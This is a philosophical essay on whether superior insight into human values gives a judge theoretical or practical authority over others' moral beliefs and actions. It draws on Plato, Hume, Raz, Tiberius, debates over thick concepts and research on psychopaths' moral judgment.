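# Moral insight and moral authority: when to defer to a wiser judge about what is good

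## The inference from insight to authority

Moral deference means holding a moral belief because someone else holds it, without seeing for oneself the reasons behind it. Whether this is sensible, or even decent, is an old question in ethics. Part of the question is whether some people know more than others about right and wrong, and whether they can pass on what they know. Another part concerns power, since a person who knows better may seem entitled to have the last word. A tempting inference connects the two: because some people understand human values better than the rest of us, we should take their word about what is good, and perhaps do as they direct.

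Suppose a woman's father has a few weeks to live. He believes that his son, who left years ago after a quarrel, is about to come home and make peace. She knows that her brother has refused. If she tells her father, he will spend some of his remaining time in grief, though he could also write to his son, or at least stop waiting. If she says nothing, he will probably die content but mistaken. She and an older friend have disagreed several times about how to treat someone, and each time she later came to think that the friend was right. The friend says that she should not tell her father.

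The line of thought that would hand the decision to the friend has four premises:

1. The judge understands human values better than we do.
2. Whoever understands values better is more often right about what is good.
3. If someone is more often right about what is good, we should adopt their verdict in place of ours.
4. Someone whose verdict we should adopt has a right to decide.

It follows that the judge has a right to decide. Premise (1) states a fact about a person, and each later premise starts where the previous one ended, so anyone who accepts all four must accept the conclusion. To resist it, one has to deny a premise or show that a phrase changes meaning partway through the argument, as several could. "Understands human values" could describe someone who can say what people care about or someone who sees what is worth caring about. "Adopt their verdict" could mean believing it or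 only acting on it. "More often right" describes a run of cases, but the daughter has only one to decide.

Someone may also accept only the earlier premises. Someone who accepts the first three but rejects (4) thinks that the daughter ought to believe her friend, but that the friend could not complain of disobedience if the daughter told her father anyway. Someone who accepts only the first two thinks that the friend is probably right and that the daughter may still have to make up her own mind.

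Plato's *Crito* contains something close to the whole inference. Socrates is in prison under sentence of death, and his friend Crito, who wants him to escape, has appealed to what people will think. Socrates replies that an athlete eats, drinks and exercises as his trainer or physician thinks best, and ruins his body if he follows the crowd instead. He asks whether we should not also follow the one rather than the many about right and wrong, "if there is anyone who knows about them" (Perseus digital library, English translation). Crito agrees. Socrates does not distinguish here between knowing, being believed and being obeyed. His comparison may also be persuasive partly because the athlete has presumably chosen his trainer, which Socrates does not mention, and that choice might be what entitles the trainer to direct him.

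In *A Plea for Moral Deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) argues that people ordinarily differ in how much they have learned about morality, which makes premise (1) less presumptuous than it can sound. He grants for the sake of argument that every normal adult is equally capable of working out what morality requires, but people still develop equal capacities unequally. Children defer to their elders because their elders have learned more. That difference would disappear once the children grew up only if moral learning stopped early in adult life or coming of age erased whatever gap remained, and he finds neither believable. His argument concerns who has more moral knowledge, so it supports the "more often right" of premise (2) directly, without relying on a claim about understanding. It also allows the advantage to be local, so the friend may know a lot about kindness and little about justice.

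### Two kinds of authority

Premise (3) concerns authority over belief, and premise (4) concerns authority over action. A theoretical authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) defines the term, is someone whose judgment that something is true gives others a reason to believe it. A doctor's diagnosis is the standard example. A practical authority issues directives that give others reasons to act. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz locates the problem in practical authority, and asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another".

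The "right to decide" in premise (4) is practical authority in a strong sense, a right to direct what others do that gives them a duty to comply. Philosophers call this duty content-independent because the subject's reason to comply comes from who issued the directive and, within limits, would be just as good if the directive were different. On this view, to obey is to do what someone says because they say it, whether or not one agrees.

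In the daughter's case, if the friend has theoretical authority, the verdict "do not tell him" gives the daughter a reason to believe that silence is right. If she tells her father anyway, she may be acting foolishly, and the friend may say so, but she has disobeyed nobody. If the friend has practical authority, the daughter has a duty to keep silent, and she breaches it by speaking even if the conversation goes well. A person can have either kind of authority without the other. A doctor can know exactly what a patient should do but have no right to command it. An office manager can have the right to set a clerk's tasks even though the clerk understands the work better.

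Being justified in interfering with someone also differs from having authority over them. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, repeat Raz's example of a man who knocks out people who have a dangerous disease and locks them up. He may be right to do so, but he exercises no authority over them. In an extreme version of the daughter's case, the friend might likewise be justified in hiding the brother's letter without having any claim to the daughter's obedience.

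Star and Delmas themselves prefer a simpler definition, on which practical authority is authority about what to do, as opposed to what to believe. Suppose a teacher knew everything about what was best for an adult student, and the student had good grounds to accept this. In their view, the teacher would then be a genuine practical authority for the student, even if no one could blame the student for ignoring the instructions. On that definition, the step from insight to authority in premise (4) is much smaller. Theories that base the right to rule on consent, and those that base it on benefit to the people it binds, differ on how, if at all, the larger step required by the fuller definition could be justified.

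### Taking advice, being persuaded and deferring

The friend's words can affect what the daughter believes in several ways, and only one of them is deference. Suppose the friend points out that the father has twice asked whether his son is coming and has twice changed the subject before she could answer. Perhaps he does not want to know. The daughter takes advice if she assesses this critically, along with everything else she knows about him, and she may end by setting it aside. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, observes that hardly anyone objects to taking moral advice in that sense. The daughter is persuaded if she comes to see the father's evasions as a reason for silence and believes in silence for that reason. She defers if she believes that she should keep silent because her friend believes it. A bare "do not tell him", with no reasons attached, is what Hills calls pure moral testimony,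 and a person who trusts it can only be deferring. (Usage varies. Sreenivasan reserves "advice" for the case in which the adviser brings one to grasp the reasons, which is persuasion here.)

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, gives the most exact account of deference. To defer, he writes, is to form and sustain a belief on the basis of "some other act of believing" the same thing. Because the belief must be sustained this way, the daughter stops deferring if she accepts the friend's verdict on trust and then, on the way home, sees for herself why the father's evasions matter, even though her belief has not changed. A rough test is to imagine that the friend later withdraws the verdict. If the daughter's belief rested on the friend's word, it loses its support, but it need not if it rests on the father's evasions.

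Howell's definition allows people to defer to their past selves. He imagines someone with moral amnesia who has forgotten his old values, learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, and adopts the belief for that reason alone. The daughter would be doing something similar if she found that she had written in her diary ten years earlier that the dying should always hear the truth, and now believed it only because she once did.

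Sreenivasan uses an example to separate deference from what might be mistaken for it. A man's poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to sleep. The man has a tiny flat and a baby. He could offer the floor, pay for a modest hotel, or ask a friend with a larger place, and he has no idea whether generosity requires the hotel. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be a reliable judge of what generosity requires. She says that paying would be excessive, that the friend's couch is perfectly good, and that he could also offer his own floor so that the cousin does not feel pushed away. Because Gina gives some reasons, Sreenivasan has to stipulate that the man accepts her judgment simply because she is reliable. Most real conversations mix reasons with deference, and the daughter might find it hard to say how much of her belief rests on her friend's reasons and how much on trust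 in her friend's judgment.

A person can also defer in action without deferring in belief. Howell might ask his wife which shirt looks best and wear the one she picks without forming his own view. He calls this active deference, and he calls adopting the belief itself doxastic deference. The daughter defers actively if she keeps quiet on her friend's word while still suspecting that her father ought to know, and doxastically if she comes to believe that he ought not to be told. Premise (3) covers both, because "adopt their verdict" could mean either. Practical authority requires only the action, so a person can comply with a directive and still think it mistaken. Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, holds that people often discuss a moral question with someone they trust, and even do what that person suggests, without giving them any authority over what is moral.

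Doxastic deference in moral matters comes in three main kinds in Howell's account, which differ in what the deferring person lacks.

In *empirical* deference, the other person knows more about the non-moral facts. In Howell's example, someone accepts that eating meat is wrong because the person who says so knows more about which animals can suffer. The friend may have sat with many dying people and know how news of this sort affects them in their last weeks. If the daughter accepts the friend's verdict for that reason, she adopts a moral conclusion, but she is relying on the friend's knowledge of dying people.

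In *derivative* deference, the other person reasons from values that the deferring person already has. Howell imagines someone asking a priest whether to lie to his parents when they ask if he thinks they were good parents. The questioner believes in both honesty and honouring his father and mother, and the priest serves as a "moral calculator" who works out which consideration prevails. The daughter is in much the same position if she cares about both candour and mercy and cannot tell which should take priority. Howell adds two variants. In one, she knows that the friend is reasoning from her values, but not which values or how the friend weighed them. In the other, the friend reasons from her values without her knowing it.

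In *foundational* deference, a person takes on a new value that does not follow from any she already held. Suppose the daughter has always thought that a comforting falsehood is worth nothing. The friend tells her that a peaceful death is good in itself, even when the peace rests on a mistake, and she believes it only because the friend does.

Howell finds empirical deference unproblematic, derivative deference somewhat troubling, and foundational deference the most troubling. He explains the difference by what deference reveals about a person's character and how it affects that character. Deferring to the friend's advice, "do not tell him", could be any of the three kinds. The friend's record of sound verdicts does not settle which, because it could come from experience of illness, skill in weighing considerations, or seeing values that the daughter misses.

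### What a verdict does

"More often right" in premise (2) assumes that there is something for the judge to be right about. How the premise works depends on whether the judge's verdict reports what is good or makes it good. Plato raised this question in the *Euthyphro* (also in the Perseus library). Euthyphro is prosecuting his own father over the death of a servant and is certain that doing so is holy. He tells Socrates that the holy is what is dear to the gods. Socrates points out that the gods quarrel about right and wrong, so the same act would be both holy and unholy. Euthyphro then revises his answer to say that the holy is what all the gods love.

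Socrates then asks whether the gods love the holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro does not follow, so Socrates gives simpler cases. A thing is a carried thing because someone carries it, not the reverse. In the same way, a thing is dear to the gods because they love it. But Euthyphro also says that the gods love the holy because it is holy. Their love therefore explains why a thing is dear to them, but does not explain why it is holy, so being holy and being dear to the gods cannot be the same. Euthyphro has mentioned something that happens to the holy, that the gods love it, but has not said what the holy is.

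A verdict is constitutive if it makes something good, and evidential if it only indicates that the thing is good. If Euthyphro had said that the gods' love makes things holy, their verdict would have been constitutive. On the answer he gives, it is at best excellent evidence. A comparison in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the difference. A diamond is made of carbon even if everyone believes otherwise, but it is worth a thousand dollars only because people value it at that.

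If the friend's verdict is evidential, premise (2) is a claim about reliability, and it could be false because people who understand a great deal about values might still be poor judges of what is good. If a judge's verdicts are constitutive, that judge cannot be wrong, and premise (2) is trivially true of them. We would then need to explain why this judge's verdicts, and not someone else's, have that power. Hardly anyone would claim that an actual friend has it. But a verdict can be evidence of what other verdicts constitute. A jeweller's estimate does not set the price of a diamond, but it is better evidence of the price than the owner's guess. Likewise, the friend could be a good guide even if what is good for the father depended on somebody's attitudes, such as the father's own.

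The main metaethical views, which concern what moral judgments are and what could make them true, differ on this. *Realism* holds that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks of them, so a person's verdict is at most evidence of those facts. *Subjectivism* holds that people who make moral judgments are reporting their own attitudes. If the friend says "telling him would be wrong", that means the friend disapproves of telling him. The daughter could accept that report as true and still approve of telling him.

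The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) defines constructivism as the view that normative truths, if there are any, depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice. According to the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, constructivists think moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, whereas realists think the procedures are correct because they track truths that already exist. For a constructivist, the outcome of the correct procedure makes a moral claim true, and the friend's opinion is evidence of what that outcome would be. *Expressivism* (van Roojen 2015) describes expressivism as the view that moral sentences conventionally express attitudes for or against something, rather than beliefs. Expressivists therefore need to explain what it means to call the friend "more often right".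 Most contemporary expressivists accept this, since they aim to vindicate everyday moral practice, which includes calling some people better judges than others.

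## Knowing what people value and knowing what is good

Whether premise (2) follows from premise (1) depends on which of three grades of insight the judge has. Predictive knowledge of values would let the daughter's friend say in advance what her father would approve of. Interpretive knowledge of values would let the friend explain what the father cares about better than he could himself. Evaluative insight would let the friend see which of those things are worth caring about. Evaluative insight supports premise (2) almost by definition, because whoever sees what is good is right about what is good. It is less clear that the other two support it at all.

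### A trickster, a biographer and a reformer

A con man visits a widow and notices a photograph of her husband in uniform. He guesses that she would be ashamed to distrust one of her husband's old comrades, so he poses as one and asks for a loan. He can predict what she will admire, resent and forgive better than her children can, and he uses this knowledge to rob her.

The robbery alone does not show that he is blind to what is good. "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it," writes Hume, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a chapter of his *Treatise*, and the trickster may know perfectly well that he is doing wrong. But his trade does not require him to know it. He needs to know what the widow will approve of, and he would need to know exactly the same thing if she were wrong to approve of it. (Sentimentalists might add that he cannot see the worth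 of what she loves unless he shares some of the feeling.)

A perfect predictor also copies people's mistakes. If the widow's moral judgments are right six times out of ten, and the trickster offers his predictions of them as his own verdicts, he will also be right six times out of ten. She would gain nothing by adopting his verdicts. He could do better by predicting what she would think after learning more or reflecting longer, but the improvement would come from the learning and reflection.

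Suppose a statesman always said that he lived for his country. His letters show that he twice refused high office to stay near his sick sister, though he blamed his own health. His biographer concludes that he cared about his sister most. The biographer could well be right, even if the statesman would have denied it. Raibley (2013), in *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, discusses two cases from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly in which people may misjudge themselves. In one, Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian, is horrified, and would probably conclude that these desires are not truly her own. In the other, which Korsgaard had used as an example of reflecting on a desire, a woman sees a piece of cake, decides that it is not worth the calories, and walks away with a sense of dignity. Arpaly points out that this woman could be severely anorexic.

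The biographer can also criticise the statesman's choices by his own standards. If he took a post abroad and left his sister alone, the biographer can call that a mistake, given what he cared about. But his letters cannot show that he was right to care about it. The biographer's account of his values could have been just as accurate if he had cared most about driving a minority out of the country.

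A reformer condemns slavery in a society where nearly everyone accepts it. She can predict her neighbours' verdicts as well as anyone, but she thinks they are wrong. If understanding values meant only predicting what people approve of, she would have no ground for disagreeing. If she is right, she knows something that she couldn't have learned from even a perfect opinion survey.

Philosophers disagree about what that is. Walzer (1985), in *Interpretation and Social Criticism*, describes three ways of doing moral philosophy. People may try to discover moral truths, invent a morality by some procedure, or interpret the morality they already have. He thinks interpretation fits everyday moral argument best. He favours the "connected critic", who argues with her own people from principles they recognise. Moral progress, where we can recognise it, has less to do with new principles, he says, than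 with bringing excluded people under the old ones. Moody-Adams (1999), in *The Idea of Moral Progress*, similarly holds that progress in moral belief deepens our grasp of concepts we already have. If they are right, the reformer does for her society roughly what the biographer does for the statesman.

But a society that professes freedom for everyone and keeps slaves can become consistent either by freeing the slaves or by amending its principle to exclude them. Walzer would reply that the best interpretation is more than the most consistent one. He compares it to the best reading of a poem, which illuminates the poem more powerfully than other readings and may overturn the accepted one. Still, preferring the reading that frees the slaves seems to require some sense of what matters, which is already evaluative insight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* also notes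 that opponents of American slavery could appeal to values Americans already held, but that it is not obvious that every case of moral progress was like this.

Walzer doubts that anyone's verdict could end such an argument, however good its source. He retells a story from the Talmud in which Rabbi Eliezer, outvoted on a point of law, calls for miracles to prove him right. A carob tree rises into the air, a stream flows backwards, and a voice from heaven declares that Eliezer is right about the law. Rabbi Joshua replies, "It is not in heaven!" Walzer thinks Joshua was right about the procedure. The miracles gave the sages no reason to interpret the law as Eliezer did, so they had to go on arguing about what it meant.

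### The is-ought objection

Hume noticed that writers on morality begin with claims about God or human affairs that use "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". He asked them to explain how they could deduce an "ought" from claims of an entirely different kind. The corresponding objection to premise (2) is that no set of facts about what people value entails that any of it is good. Someone could accept all the facts about what everyone admires, what they would admire tomorrow, and why, and still deny without contradiction that those things are good.

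Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, states Hume's Law as the general thesis that no satisfiable set of descriptive sentences entails a normative sentence. A set is satisfiable if its sentences could all be true together. The thesis needs this condition because contradictory premises entail everything.

The thesis is open to counterexamples in this simple form. Pigden (2025), reviewing Gillian Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, recounts one from the logician Arthur Prior. "Tea-drinking is common in England" entails "Either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be ..." If this either-or sentence is normative, Prior has derived a normative sentence from a descriptive one. If it is descriptive, he can combine it with "Tea-drinking is not common in England" and derive the normative sentence "All New Zealanders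 ought to be shot" from two descriptive ones.

Philosophers have since repaired the thesis and proved the repaired versions. In Pigden's version, if a moral term appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, replacing it with any other term of the same grammatical kind leaves the argument valid. Prior's first argument is just as valid if it ends "or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", so its validity does not depend on its moral content. His second argument already has moral content in a premise. But if "Everyone admires loyalty, so loyalty is good" were valid, "Everyone admires loyalty, so loyalty is purple" would be valid too. Adding more facts about who admires loyalty, and why, would not make the argument valid.

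With similar repairs, Russell's proof also covers other barriers of this kind, such as those between claims about the past and claims about the future, and between claims about particular things and general claims. Pigden concludes that Hume's Law does not support the view that moral claims are neither true nor false, since nobody infers from these other barriers that general claims or claims about the future are neither true nor false.

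The comparison with the future also shows the limits of the objection to premise (2). Past sunrises do not entail that the sun will rise tomorrow, but they are good evidence that it will. Likewise, what people value might be good evidence of what is good. There might even be a necessary connection between the two, though Pigden argues that such a connection would not be a truth of logic. A defender of premise (2) therefore needs a further claim linking what people value to what is good, and which claim is available depends on what morality is.

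### What superior knowledge would establish

For a realist, facts about what people value bear on what is good only if people tend to value things because they are good, much as people tend to believe that it is raining because it is. We do not seem simply to perceive moral truth in the way that we perceive a computer screen, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* observes. Without some other account of how people's values respond to the good, a judge who knows those values has collected a great deal of testimony from witnesses of unknown reliability. (Sarah McGrath finds a further puzzle for realists in our suspicion of moral deference, according to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*.)

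Realists who think that goodness is part of the natural world can hope that studying people will reveal what is good for them as well as what they value. Raibley mentions Richard Boyd's suggestion that well-being may be something like a natural kind, whose nature people can discover only through partly empirical investigation. If so, a long study of how people live, what they come to regret and what sustains them would be research into their good, and their approval would be only part of the evidence.

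Subjectivism makes it much easier to get from values to moral truth. Hume writes that if you examine a wilful murder, you will find passions, motives and thoughts, but no vice until you look into yourself and find a feeling of disapproval. Taken literally, this means that someone who calls the murder vicious is saying only that they have this feeling. The trickster who can predict the widow's disapproval would then know when she is right to call something wrong, and the biographer might know this about the statesman better than the statesman did. But the same claim could be false when someone else made it. The reformer and her neighbours would all be speaking truly, because they would be reporting different feelings. Hume adds that a feeling counts as moral only when we consider a character in general, without reference to our own interest. The trickster would therefore have to know what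 the widow would feel if she set her interests aside, which she may never have done.

Relativists hold that moral claims are true relative to a society's moral code. If the code permits an act, then on this view the act is permissible, and anyone who denies this "is simply mistaken" (Kagan, *Answering Moral Skepticism*). An expert on the code would therefore be an expert on what members of that society may do. But the code could be either what people think it says or what its fundamental standards imply. If it is what people think it says, an opinion survey could settle moral questions, and a reformer would be wrong as long as most people disagreed with her. If it is what the standards imply, the whole society could be mistaken, and someone who knew how to interpret the standards could show this.

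That would not help a dissident who rejects the fundamental standards themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks why those standards should have authority over her. A relativist might answer that reasonable and well-informed members of the society would accept them, but then has to explain why only members count. People also belong to several groups whose codes may conflict, and which group matters is itself a moral question.

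If constructivism is true, how much it helps to know people's values depends on whether those values enter the procedure that settles moral questions. Walzer describes a version, which he admits is a caricature, in which they do not. Travellers from different cultures meet in outer space, lose all memory of their own values, and agree on rules for living together. He compares the result to a Hilton hotel and asks why the travellers should live by the agreed rules once they get home. A judge who knew what the travellers valued at home would have no advantage in working out what they would agree to. In another version, which he thinks is closer to the philosopher John Rawls's own, people ignore their position in society but keep shared values such as liberty and equality, so knowing those values well would help a judge work out the result.

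According to expressivists, when we call people who understand values "more often right", we are endorsing the attitudes that their understanding leads them to. The daughter may endorse her friend's way of responding to people because it takes account of more of what she cares about, but she would make no logical error by refusing to endorse it, however much her friend knows. Severini's *Moral Expertise and Moral Understanding* offers an account of this general kind, which bases moral expertise on understanding instead of knowledge and does not assume realism.

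### What is good for a person

Predictive knowledge would be enough for moral truth only if a very literal subjectivism, or the survey version of relativism, were correct. We could more plausibly use it to learn what is good for a particular person, which philosophers call well-being or welfare. Well-being is different from moral goodness. Raibley observes that if they were the same, wicked people could never flourish and virtuous people's lives could never go badly for them.

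Many philosophers think that a person's good must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. Peter Railton, whom Raibley quotes, calls a view that denies this "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Moral requirements do not seem to need such a connection. A man who owes money ought to repay it whether or not repaying it appeals to him.

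Raibley's example of a political dissident shows the difference. She is 29, comfortably off, and values democratic reform above everything else. She protests publicly, knowing this will put her in prison for years. We can learn a lot from her values about whether the protest is good for her, though we would also need to know what she will care about later and how much prison will frustrate it. The moral merit of the protest does not depend on whether it sacrifices her welfare.

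The connection between values and well-being is central to the work of the philosopher Valerie Tiberius. If well-being is just getting what one wants, argues Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, it hardly looks like an ideal, because someone with anorexia may want above all to be thin. If it is a list of objective goods, a person may see no reason to care about having them. She therefore proposes an ideal anchored in each person's psychology. (Theories based on what someone would want if fully informed have a similar aim.)

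In her account, people value something when they have a coordinated pattern of emotions and motivations towards it and take it as relevant to how their lives are going. Someone who values being a parent plans time with her child, enjoys it, and is disappointed to miss a ballet recital. A person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils values that suit her emotions, that she can fulfil together, and that she sees as making her life go well.

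People can be wrong about this. Jane values creativity and accomplishment and has devoted herself to writing novels, but she has no talent for it. A friend who understood her well might see that another art would give her more of what she cares about. Here interpretive knowledge supports a verdict about what is good for someone, so premise (2) is at its most plausible. But Tiberius thinks that several different lives may be about equally good for Jane, and that her choices will close off some and open others, so the friend should not expect to find one right answer.

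Tiberius's theory has some uncomfortable results. A reviewer of her later book, *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, considers someone who values nothing more than counting blades of grass and a slave who has come to value a life of slavery. Tiberius allows criticism of their values only from within their own value systems, so she concedes that these lives could go well for them under certain conditions. The reviewer also describes someone so depressed that they value nothing. Their life seems to go badly, but they have no unfulfilled values that would explain why. If some things are good or bad for people regardless of what they value, a judge needs to know about those too.

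Someone who correctly judges what is good for a friend may still not be able to help. In *Helping Friends*, Tiberius (2014) describes Liam, who is about to marry a controlling and unappreciative man. His therapist, mother and friends could all have the same true opinion of the marriage, but how they could help differs. His therapist can probably be blunt. His mother, who has never really accepted that he is gay, would probably help most by saying nothing. His friends might be able to talk with him about how the relationship affects what is important to him.

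In her earlier example of Joe, a gay evangelical Christian, Tiberius admits she would be inclined to talk him into joining another church. But Joe may be unable to stop believing that he would be damned, or may not care much about romance. He may also decide she has never understood his faith, and lose one of the few people he can talk to.

Tiberius thinks it can make sense to override someone's current values for their own good if those values are truly harmful, the person could change, the helper has the right relationship with them, and the helper is well placed to know all this. The conditions become stricter as the help becomes more intrusive. The right relationship depends on trust, intimacy, tact and how far the two lives are intertwined. Divorced partners may know each other better than anyone else, but they are in no position to advise each other because neither can assume the other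 means well. The widow would have the same reason to refuse the trickster's advice, however well he understood her.

The daughter's friend may know the father well enough to judge that the news would ruin his last weeks. But if he has always valued knowing the truth, on Tiberius's account silence would frustrate something he cares about even if he never found out, and the friend would have to weigh that against his peace of mind. The father also has little time to come to value anything else. These considerations bear on what is good for him, but the daughter might still wrong him by keeping silent, even if silence were best for him.

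## Insight without shared feeling

Suppose the daughter learned that her friend had never felt pity, guilt or grief, and had worked out how to treat people by watching closely for years to see what hurt them and what they later forgave. The friend's past verdicts would be just as sound, but the daughter might wonder whether the friend had ever seen what was wrong with hurting people or had only learned what people say about it.

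Sentimentalists, who think that moral judgment or moral truth depends on feelings, would take her doubt seriously. Rationalists think that moral judgment comes from reasoning, and that feelings either result from that reasoning or aid it. *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment* (May 2018) defends such a view.

The daughter's doubt could rest on any of three claims. The acquisition claim is that nobody can acquire moral concepts without first having the right feelings. The application claim is that someone without those feelings will misjudge new cases. The significance claim is that someone without them could judge every case correctly and still not understand why the verdicts matter. Some of these claims could be true and others false. A musician who went deaf at forty needed her hearing to learn what a minor chord is, but she can still pick out the minor chords in a score.

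Premise (2) concerns how often the judge is right, so it depends mainly on the application claim. The significance claim bears on premise (1), because a judge who missed the point of moral verdicts would hardly understand human values.

### Hume's argument from motivation

Hume gives the classic argument for sentimentalism in the same chapter as his remarks on "is" and "ought". He argues that moral opinions cannot come from reason alone, because they influence what people do and reason alone never does. He infers their influence from the trouble people take to teach them.

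Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Hume thinks that reason only discovers what is true or false, and that a passion or an action cannot be either. Reason can affect conduct indirectly, when we use it to learn that something we would want exists or to work out how to get it. In his example, a man sees a fruit from a distance, wrongly thinks it delicious, and chooses a bad way of reaching it. He has made both of the mistakes of reason that can affect conduct, and we feel sorry for him but do not blame him.

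Hume compares a man who murders his father to an oak sapling that overtops and kills its parent tree. The relation is the same in both cases, since the offspring destroys its parent, yet nobody thinks the sapling guilty. Hume infers that we cannot have found the man's guilt by examining relations. The obvious objection is that the man chose to kill, but Hume replies that the choice is only a different cause of the same relation. This reply seems weak, because the son betrayed someone who trusted him, which a sapling cannot do, and an observer without feelings could notice that difference.

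Hume concludes that morality is "more properly felt than judg'd of". Feeling a particular pleasure at the sight of someone's generosity is already finding it virtuous, so we do not infer the virtue from the pleasure. If so, the unfeeling friend lacks the judgment itself, and not merely some evidence about virtue.

Moral judgment still requires a lot of reasoning. In his second *Enquiry*, Hume says that the final verdict on a character probably depends on a feeling that nature has given to everyone, but that people often have to draw fine distinctions, compare distant cases and establish facts before they can feel it properly. The friend could do all of this for the daughter, working out how long her father has, whether he has half guessed the truth, and what he would do with the news, and then leave the final verdict to her.

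Rationalists deny that reason is so inert. But even if Hume's argument succeeds, it leaves an unfeeling judge better placed than one might expect. Hume compares virtue and vice to colours and heat, which he takes to be perceptions in the mind. A colour-blind dyer with the right instrument can tell which cloth his customers will see as red. Likewise, if people's feelings fix what is right, a judge who has none could find out what is right by studying theirs. If feelings are instead part of moral judgment, the judge's conclusions would not be moral judgments, but they could still be true and other people could still rely on them. (Not everyone who ties moral truth to a judge's reactions makes the judge emotional: Roderick Firth's ideal observer is dispassionate.)

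### Concepts without a visible shape

The strongest support for the application claim comes from thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls an act "cruel" condemns it, as they would by calling it "wrong", but also describes what sort of act it was. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that nobody could master such a concept from outside the evaluative outlook it belongs to.

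The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reconstructs McDowell's argument that we cannot split the concept of lewdness into a description, say "overt sexual display", and an attitude of disapproval. If we could, and the description fitted exactly the acts that competent speakers call lewd, someone could learn to use the word correctly without any idea why people disapprove of those acts. McDowell thinks that nobody could do this. Someone who didn't understand the sexual morality behind the word would have only a list of acts that others had called lewd, and no way to extend it to new acts.

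This argument draws on a more general thesis called shapelessness, which holds that the things falling under an evaluative concept have no real similarity that a person could pick out in non-evaluative terms. For example, it is cruel to mimic a child's stammer, to leave a fox alive in a trap overnight, or to tell a man in detail why his wife prefers his brother. These acts all cause pain, but dentistry also causes pain and isn't cruel. It is hard to say what else the three acts share without using "cruel" or a similar word.

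Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* defends McDowell using a sample description of courage as strength and determination in the face of conflict. A man who slaps every crying baby in a hospital room so that he can read fits this description, but he isn't courageous. If we add that his determination must be appropriate, we put an evaluation back into the description. The example shows that this description fails, but others might do better. For instance, a description that required some risk to the agent would exclude this man.

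Non-cognitivists, such as expressivists, reply that description and evaluation can be separated. Croom quotes an example from Allan Gibbard about a tribe, the Kumi, who have the word "gopa". When they see someone kill an outsider in the face of danger, they conclude that the act is gopa and then glory in it. A visitor could learn which killings are gopa and find every one of them appalling. R. M. Hare thought that speakers could also remove the evaluation from ordinary words, for instance by calling someone "rude" in a tone that doesn't condemn them.

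"Gopa" is an easy case because Gibbard supplied the description himself. Nobody has supplied one for "cruel". That is some evidence for shapelessness, though people can often recognise a pattern they cannot put into words.

Non-cognitivists aside, someone can separate description from evaluation and still accept much of what McDowell says. His argument works only against views on which the description alone settles what falls under the concept, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* points out. One could instead take "selfish" to mean roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The description and the evaluation are then distinct parts, but nobody can apply the word without some idea of what is bad. (Blomberg reads McDowell as also arguing that non-cognitivists need the simpler analysis if they are to treat moral discussion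 as rational.)

So there is a good case that anyone who applies thick concepts to new cases must grasp the outlook behind them, though they need not share it. Bernard Williams, who accepted McDowell's argument, said that an anthropologist must "grasp imaginatively" the evaluative point of a word such as "chaste". She has to see why the word matters to the people who use it, at least while she works out how they will use it next, but she need not adopt their outlook. An atheist historian may know exactly what a medieval monk would have called blasphemous and think none of it was wrong. Her skill with the monk's concept gives her insight into what is good only if the concept was a good one to have.

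Williams's outsider therefore does not need to share the community's feelings, but she may still rely on her own. The historian has presumably seen others mock something she held dear, even if it was not a sacrament. Her success does not settle whether someone who had never felt anything could do the same.

### What psychopaths get right

Philosophers have looked for evidence in psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include superficial charm, dishonesty, and a lack of empathy and guilt. *Are psychopaths moral-psychologically impaired?* (Larsen, 2020) quotes the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who compared the psychopath to a colour-blind man. He can repeat the words and say he understands, but nothing in his experience could show him that he does not.

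If Cleckley was right, psychopaths should do badly on tests of moral judgment, and an early experiment suggested that they do. Most people distinguish moral wrongs, such as hitting a waiter, from breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to a restaurant. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested ten psychopaths and ten other people. The psychopaths tended to condemn breaches of convention as strongly as moral wrongs, perhaps because they were prisoners who wanted to show that they knew the rules. Blair could not fully replicate the result, and according to Larsen all later studies of this kind found that psychopaths can draw the distinction.

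May describes one such study, in which the experimenters removed the incentive to condemn everything by telling inmates that the community regarded only half of the acts as moral violations. Inmates with higher psychopathy scores sorted the acts no less accurately than the rest, though those with more emotional deficits and antisocial tendencies did somewhat worse. But the instruction also allowed inmates to succeed by working out what the community thought, which a trickster can do as well as anyone.

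In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 healthy men. Each man considered 21 dilemmas about harming someone for a benefit. Seven were impersonal, such as whether to flip a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. The other 14 were personal, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Each dilemma ended with a yes-or-no question that named the act and began "Would you". All three groups said yes more often to the impersonal harms, and the groups did not differ significantly on either kind of dilemma. In a separate stress test, the hormone cortisol rose significantly in both comparison groups but not in the psychopaths, which suggests that their emotional responses were flatter. Cima and colleagues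 concluded that normal emotional processing is not necessary for judgments of this kind, and that psychopaths know what is right but do not care.

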